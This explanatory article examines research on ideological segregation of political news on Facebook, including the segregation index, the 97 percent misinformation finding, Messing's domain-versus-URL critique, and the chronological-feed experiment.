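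In the 2026 data, 23 percent of US Facebook users received nearly 80 percent of the content from untrustworthy sources, according to UTS. For the most exposed 2.5 percent, those sources supplied about 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from Pages and Groups. The experiment found no measurable change among heavy consumers either, though the estimates for them are less precise. But average survey answers are a poor guide to the harms Nyhan has in mind, because the average would hardly move if one heavy consumer in ten thousand turned to violence.

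In July 2023, Nick Clegg of Meta said that a growing body of research gives little reason to blame social media for harmful polarization, or to think that it meaningfully changes people's main political views and behavior (Inquirer, *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*). The first papers can't support a claim that broad. They cover a few changes to Facebook and Instagram over three months, and the 2018 deactivation experiment had already found an effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues also argue that an algorithm may have political effects even if switching it off does not reverse them.

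None of the project's first experiments found a measurable effect on polarization, although *Science* put the words "Wired to Split" on its cover, which suggests that Facebook's design divides people. The best support for that idea comes from the segregation study, which found that liberals and conservatives saw very different political news. But the study did not test whether seeing that news changed anyone's opinions.

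## How liberals and conservatives came to see different news

The segregation study covers links to political news that US Facebook users shared more than 100 times between 1 September 2020 and 1 February 2021. Iyer puts the total at about 640,000 URLs (individual pages) on about 35,000 domains (whole websites). A Meta classifier had scored the political leaning of the 208 million adults in the study from 0 to 1. The researchers counted people at 0.35 or below as liberal, people at 0.65 or above as conservative, and everyone in between as neither.

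Posts with these links made up 3.9 percent of everything US adults saw on Facebook in those months. The data leave out political statements, images and videos that did not link to a news page, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*.

### How the researchers measured separation

Suppose a radio host's Page posts a link to a story about postal ballots, and some of its followers reshare it. The potential audience is the Page's followers and the friends of everyone who reshared the link, perhaps 50,000 people. Of these, 8,000 might see the link in their feeds, and 500 might engage with it. If conservatives are 60 percent of the potential audience, 70 percent of those who see the link and 85 percent of those who engage with it, the audience becomes more one-sided at each step.

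To combine all the links into one number, the researchers used a segregation index that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro introduced in 2011. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, write it in this form:

S = Σ (Cᵢ / C) × (Cᵢ / vᵢ) − Σ (Lᵢ / L) × (Cᵢ / vᵢ)

Cᵢ and Lᵢ are the numbers of conservatives and liberals in the audience of outlet i, and vᵢ is Cᵢ + Lᵢ. C and L are the totals across all outlets. The first sum is the conservative share of the audience for the average conservative's news, and the second is the same share for the average liberal's news.

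For example, outlet A might have an audience of 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and outlet B the reverse. The conservative share of an outlet's audience is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the average conservative and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for the average liberal. The index is the difference, 0.36.

The researchers found segregation of about 0.35 for domains, based on the people who actually saw the links. Political news on Facebook was therefore about as divided as it would be if everyone read one of these two outlets.

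They also gave each domain and each URL a favorability score: the number of conservatives in its audience minus the number of liberals, divided by the total of the two. Outlet A scores 0.6 and outlet B scores −0.6. These scores show which domains and URLs have one-sided audiences, which the index does not show because it describes the news supply as a whole.

### A separate corner on the right

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) report that audiences for political news were highly segregated by ideology. Segregation was higher among users who saw the news than among those who could have seen it, and higher still among those who engaged with it. They also found a large set of sources and stories that almost only conservatives saw. Liberals had some sources of their own, but far fewer.

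News from Pages and Groups had more divided audiences than news from friends. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that this makes sense because people keep friends they disagree with but have no reason to follow a Page they dislike.

The asymmetry is in the number of sources and links, which is different from the number of readers. Braghieri and colleagues found that in 2019, liberals accounted for 36 percent of the views of widely shared articles from about 100 leading US news sites, and conservatives for 25 percent. They used a different measure of ideology and a narrower set of sites, so their figures don't contradict the *Science* paper. But the figures are a reason not to infer from the larger number of conservative links that there were more conservative readers.

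Although the audiences for political news were divided, Iyer notes that the project's study of like-minded sources found only 20.6 percent of users got more than three quarters of everything they saw from their own political side.

### What the 97 percent means

According to AllSides (2023), 97 percent of the political news pages that Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers. This is the study's most quoted number, and Northeastern's article describes it more loosely, as 97 percent of misinformation coming from the political right. But the researchers measured who saw each page, not the politics of whoever wrote it.

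The 97 percent is the share of false pages that had more conservative than liberal viewers. It doesn't mean that conservatives were 97 percent of the viewers, or that most of what conservatives read was false. A false page with 51 conservative and 49 liberal viewers counts as much as one that only conservatives saw. Many of the audiences were lopsided, though, because the researchers found most of the misinformation in the part of the news supply with an almost entirely conservative audience. They did not find that ranking or resharing made the audiences for misinformation more segregated.

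A harder problem is that fact-checkers choose what to check. Conservatives have long accused Meta's fact-checkers of bias, and Mark Zuckerberg made the same complaint in January 2025, when he announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. If the fact-checkers examined claims popular on the right more closely than others, they would have found more false pages there.

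That could explain part of the imbalance, but probably not all of it. If equal numbers of false pages had circulated on each side, the fact-checkers would have had to catch those with conservative audiences at about 32 times the rate of those with liberal audiences.

Some evidence also doesn't depend on Meta's partners. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, rated 1,231 popular news domains with a quality score that combines six expert sources. Low-quality domains were concentrated at the conservative end, and the most conservative users clicked on them most. The overall correlation between conservative leaning and low quality was weak, at 0.35. The same tilt appears in several separate rating systems, which a critic would have to explain if they argued that the expert raters share the fact-checkers' politics.

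### Did ranking add to the separation?

Facebook employees had studied this question in an earlier *Science* paper. In a summary of that paper, Facebook (2015) said that its feed showed people content slightly more aligned with their own ideology. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, left the company in January 2020 and later joined New York University. In September 2023 he challenged the new study in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023).

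Messing accepted that political news on Facebook was highly segregated, but he objected to the claim that feed ranking had made it more so. Segregation was higher in the exposed audience than in the potential audience when the researchers grouped links by domain. But he wrote that there was no meaningful overall difference when they looked at each URL separately.

Measuring segregation by website and by URL can give different scores because a website can have a mixed audience even if none of its pages do. For example, a site might have two pages, one with 90 conservative readers and 10 liberal ones, and the other with 10 conservatives and 90 liberals. The site as a whole has 100 of each, so it scores 0. By URL, the score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.64.

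This can also make segregation appear to rise when it hasn't. The earlier example of outlets A and B could also include YouTube, with one video that 80 conservatives and 20 liberals could see and another that 20 conservatives and 80 liberals could see. Measured by domain, YouTube looks perfectly mixed and lowers the index to 0.18. If the ranking software then hides all YouTube links, the index by domain doubles to 0.36. The index by URL stays at 0.36, because people's news is as one-sided as before.

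Messing suggests something like this in a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023). He says links to sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Twitter may have ranked poorly, perhaps because Facebook favoured its own videos or demoted more of those links as spam or misinformation. He has no direct evidence for this.

González-Bailón and colleagues themselves wrote that an analysis by domain probably understates segregation, so it is awkward to rely on domains for the claim about ranking.

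Counting by URL has a weakness too, because people who visit different pages may still read the same news. Braghieri and colleagues found one Associated Press story that appeared word for word on four news sites. Its favorability score was −0.53 at Business Insider and 0.55 at the New York Post. The segregation index for the four copies was 0.10, even though everyone had read the same text.

### The authors' reply

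González-Bailón and Lazer replied in the same issue, pointing out that the overall URL figure combines opposing effects. After ranking, segregation rose for links posted by users and Pages but fell by a large amount for links in Groups. They could not explain the fall. They also found an increase among the people most interested in politics, which they considered statistically significant for most of the period. They thought Messing had understated the differences for users and Pages by calling them "traces".

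They added that Messing had overlooked a second measure. After ranking, favorability scores clustered more at the two extremes, and the group of links seen almost only by conservatives grew. This held both by domain and by URL.

Messing is right that the study did not show a rise in the overall index by URL for all links together, and the abstract's statement that segregation increases from potential to actual exposure needs that qualification. But an average near zero is weak evidence that ranking had no effect if it pushed audiences apart in one part of Facebook and together in another. The conservative bubble also grew, which the index can miss.

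In his post, Messing also reads the study's data as showing that ranking exposed both liberals and conservatives to more liberal content. This is compatible with a growing bubble on the right, because the average conservative can see more liberal news while some conservative links reach fewer liberals.

### The chronological-feed experiment

Both sides also cited the project's experiment with chronological feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to the normal feed or a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political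 attitudes did not measurably change.

Iyer reports what happened to the balance of sources on Facebook.

| Share of the feed | Normal ranking | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Like-minded views per cross-cutting view | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Ranking showed users more content from both political sides and less from sources in the middle. It barely changed the balance between a user's own side and the other one. González-Bailón and Lazer wrote in their reply that ranking raised like-minded exposure more than it lowered cross-cutting exposure, but by these figures it raised both.

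Those percentages cover everything in the feed, including holiday photos. Messing pointed instead to the experiment's supplementary results on politics, where ranking reduced political content from like-minded sources. He took this as evidence against the filter bubble, the idea that ranking software hides opposing views. The evidence is not very strong, because ranking reduced political content of every kind. Ranking can reduce the amount of partisan news people see without making the audience for each story more mixed.

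The authors answered mainly that the experiment was designed to compare two feeds among volunteers, not to compare potential with actual exposure. Participants with chronological feeds also saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was still ranking, so the experiment could not completely remove the influence of ranking. Facebook's emergency election measures were in force for part of both studies, so neither study tested its ordinary software alone.

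### Choices and recommendations

Facebook's recommendations affect who is in the potential audience, and even a perfect comparison of potential and exposed audiences would miss that effect. Messing concedes in his post that his 2015 paper gave this too little weight when it attributed exposure more to individual choice than to algorithms. The 2023 paper's supplement includes a similar point.

Nyhan's point that choice and ranking are hard to separate applies here too. When the host of Reimagining the Internet asked him whether Facebook was separating people or people were separating themselves, he said the like-minded study was not designed to distinguish the two. Guess told Grossmann that an experiment can change one thing and hold the rest constant, but this gives only "one slice of a very complex picture".

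If Facebook suggests a hunting Group to a man because his friends belong to it, and he joins and reads the political links its members post, then both his choices and Facebook's software have affected what news he sees. The segregation study would count him in the potential audience for those links, which it measures before feed ranking.

### Later measurements

In a September 2025 version of their paper, Fraxanet and colleagues tracked clicks on news from January 2017 to December 2020, which helps show how typical autumn 2020 was. The gap in average political leaning between the sites liberals and conservatives clicked on mostly shrank, then widened sharply in 2020. Most of the increase came from conservatives clicking on more extreme sites, while liberals' habits stayed fairly stable.

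The division between liberal and conservative news audiences on Facebook increased sharply at about the time of a change to the platform's ranking, probably in March 2020. The researchers could not tell whether that change or outside events caused the increase. The segregation study began a few months later, so its results may overstate how divided these audiences were in calmer years.

Braghieri and colleagues measured the political slant of news by its content rather than its audience. Two experts rated 3,759 articles from very left-wing to very right-wing without being told which outlet had published them. The researchers used most of these ratings to train a language model, which scored about a million articles from 2019. For widely shared articles, they combined the scores with Facebook data on who had seen, clicked on and shared each one.

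The average article that Republicans clicked on was well to the right of the average one for Democrats. The gap was 89 percent as large as the distance between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article, and 53 percent larger than it would have been if the researchers had given every article its outlet's average score. This supports Messing's case for analyzing individual articles rather than whole websites. It also answers the worry about identical wire stories, because the two groups were reading differently slanted articles.

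The articles in people's feeds accounted for 83 percent of this gap, and people's choices about which of them to click accounted for the rest. What appears in a feed depends on friends, Pages, Groups and ranking. The researchers roughly estimated that a feed containing only what friends shared would still produce at least 60 percent of the gap in what people saw, which leaves at most 40 percent for Pages, Groups and ranking combined.

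They also used a separate panel of browsing records to compare social media with going straight to a news site's homepage. The partisan gap was almost the same, at 0.52 points on a five-point scale for social media and 0.50 for homepages. Among people who started at a homepage, the gap came almost entirely from which sites they chose. On social media, Republicans and Democrats also seemed to read different articles from the same site, although the evidence for this is statistically weak. Facebook may therefore separate people in a different way from ordinary browsing without separating them much more.

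Links to news sites are also only part of the political content on Facebook. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analysed posts made between 2012 and 2023 in a sample of the Pages and Groups that 1,115 Americans followed. About 18 percent of the content these people could have seen was political. Pages and Groups with no political purpose, such as those for hobbies, produced 31 percent of the political posts. The segregation study would have missed any of those posts that did not link to political news, so it can't show whether political talk in, for example, a gardening Group is as divided as political news.

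### What has changed since 2020

As Facebook has recommended more posts from accounts users do not follow, a post's potential audience has become harder to define. González-Bailón and Lazer mention this change as a reason for more research in their reply to Messing. If Facebook can recommend a video to anyone, the video's potential audience is close to the entire platform. Comparing that audience with the people who saw the video no longer isolates what happens to posts from accounts users chose to follow.

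Followed Pages and Groups still supplied 30 to 40 percent of feed views in 2021 and 2022, according to figures from Meta that Zaman and colleagues cite. In early 2021 Facebook began to show less political content. Zaman and colleagues estimate that this reduced the number of political posts by only about half a percent and did not change their share of all posts. But they counted the posts that Pages and Groups published, so they would not have seen a large drop in how often those posts appeared in people's feeds.

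Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate one another's. This makes the misinformation result hard to update. To repeat the 97 percent calculation for recent American news, researchers would need another way to decide which pages were false, and a different method could change the result even if audiences had stayed the same.
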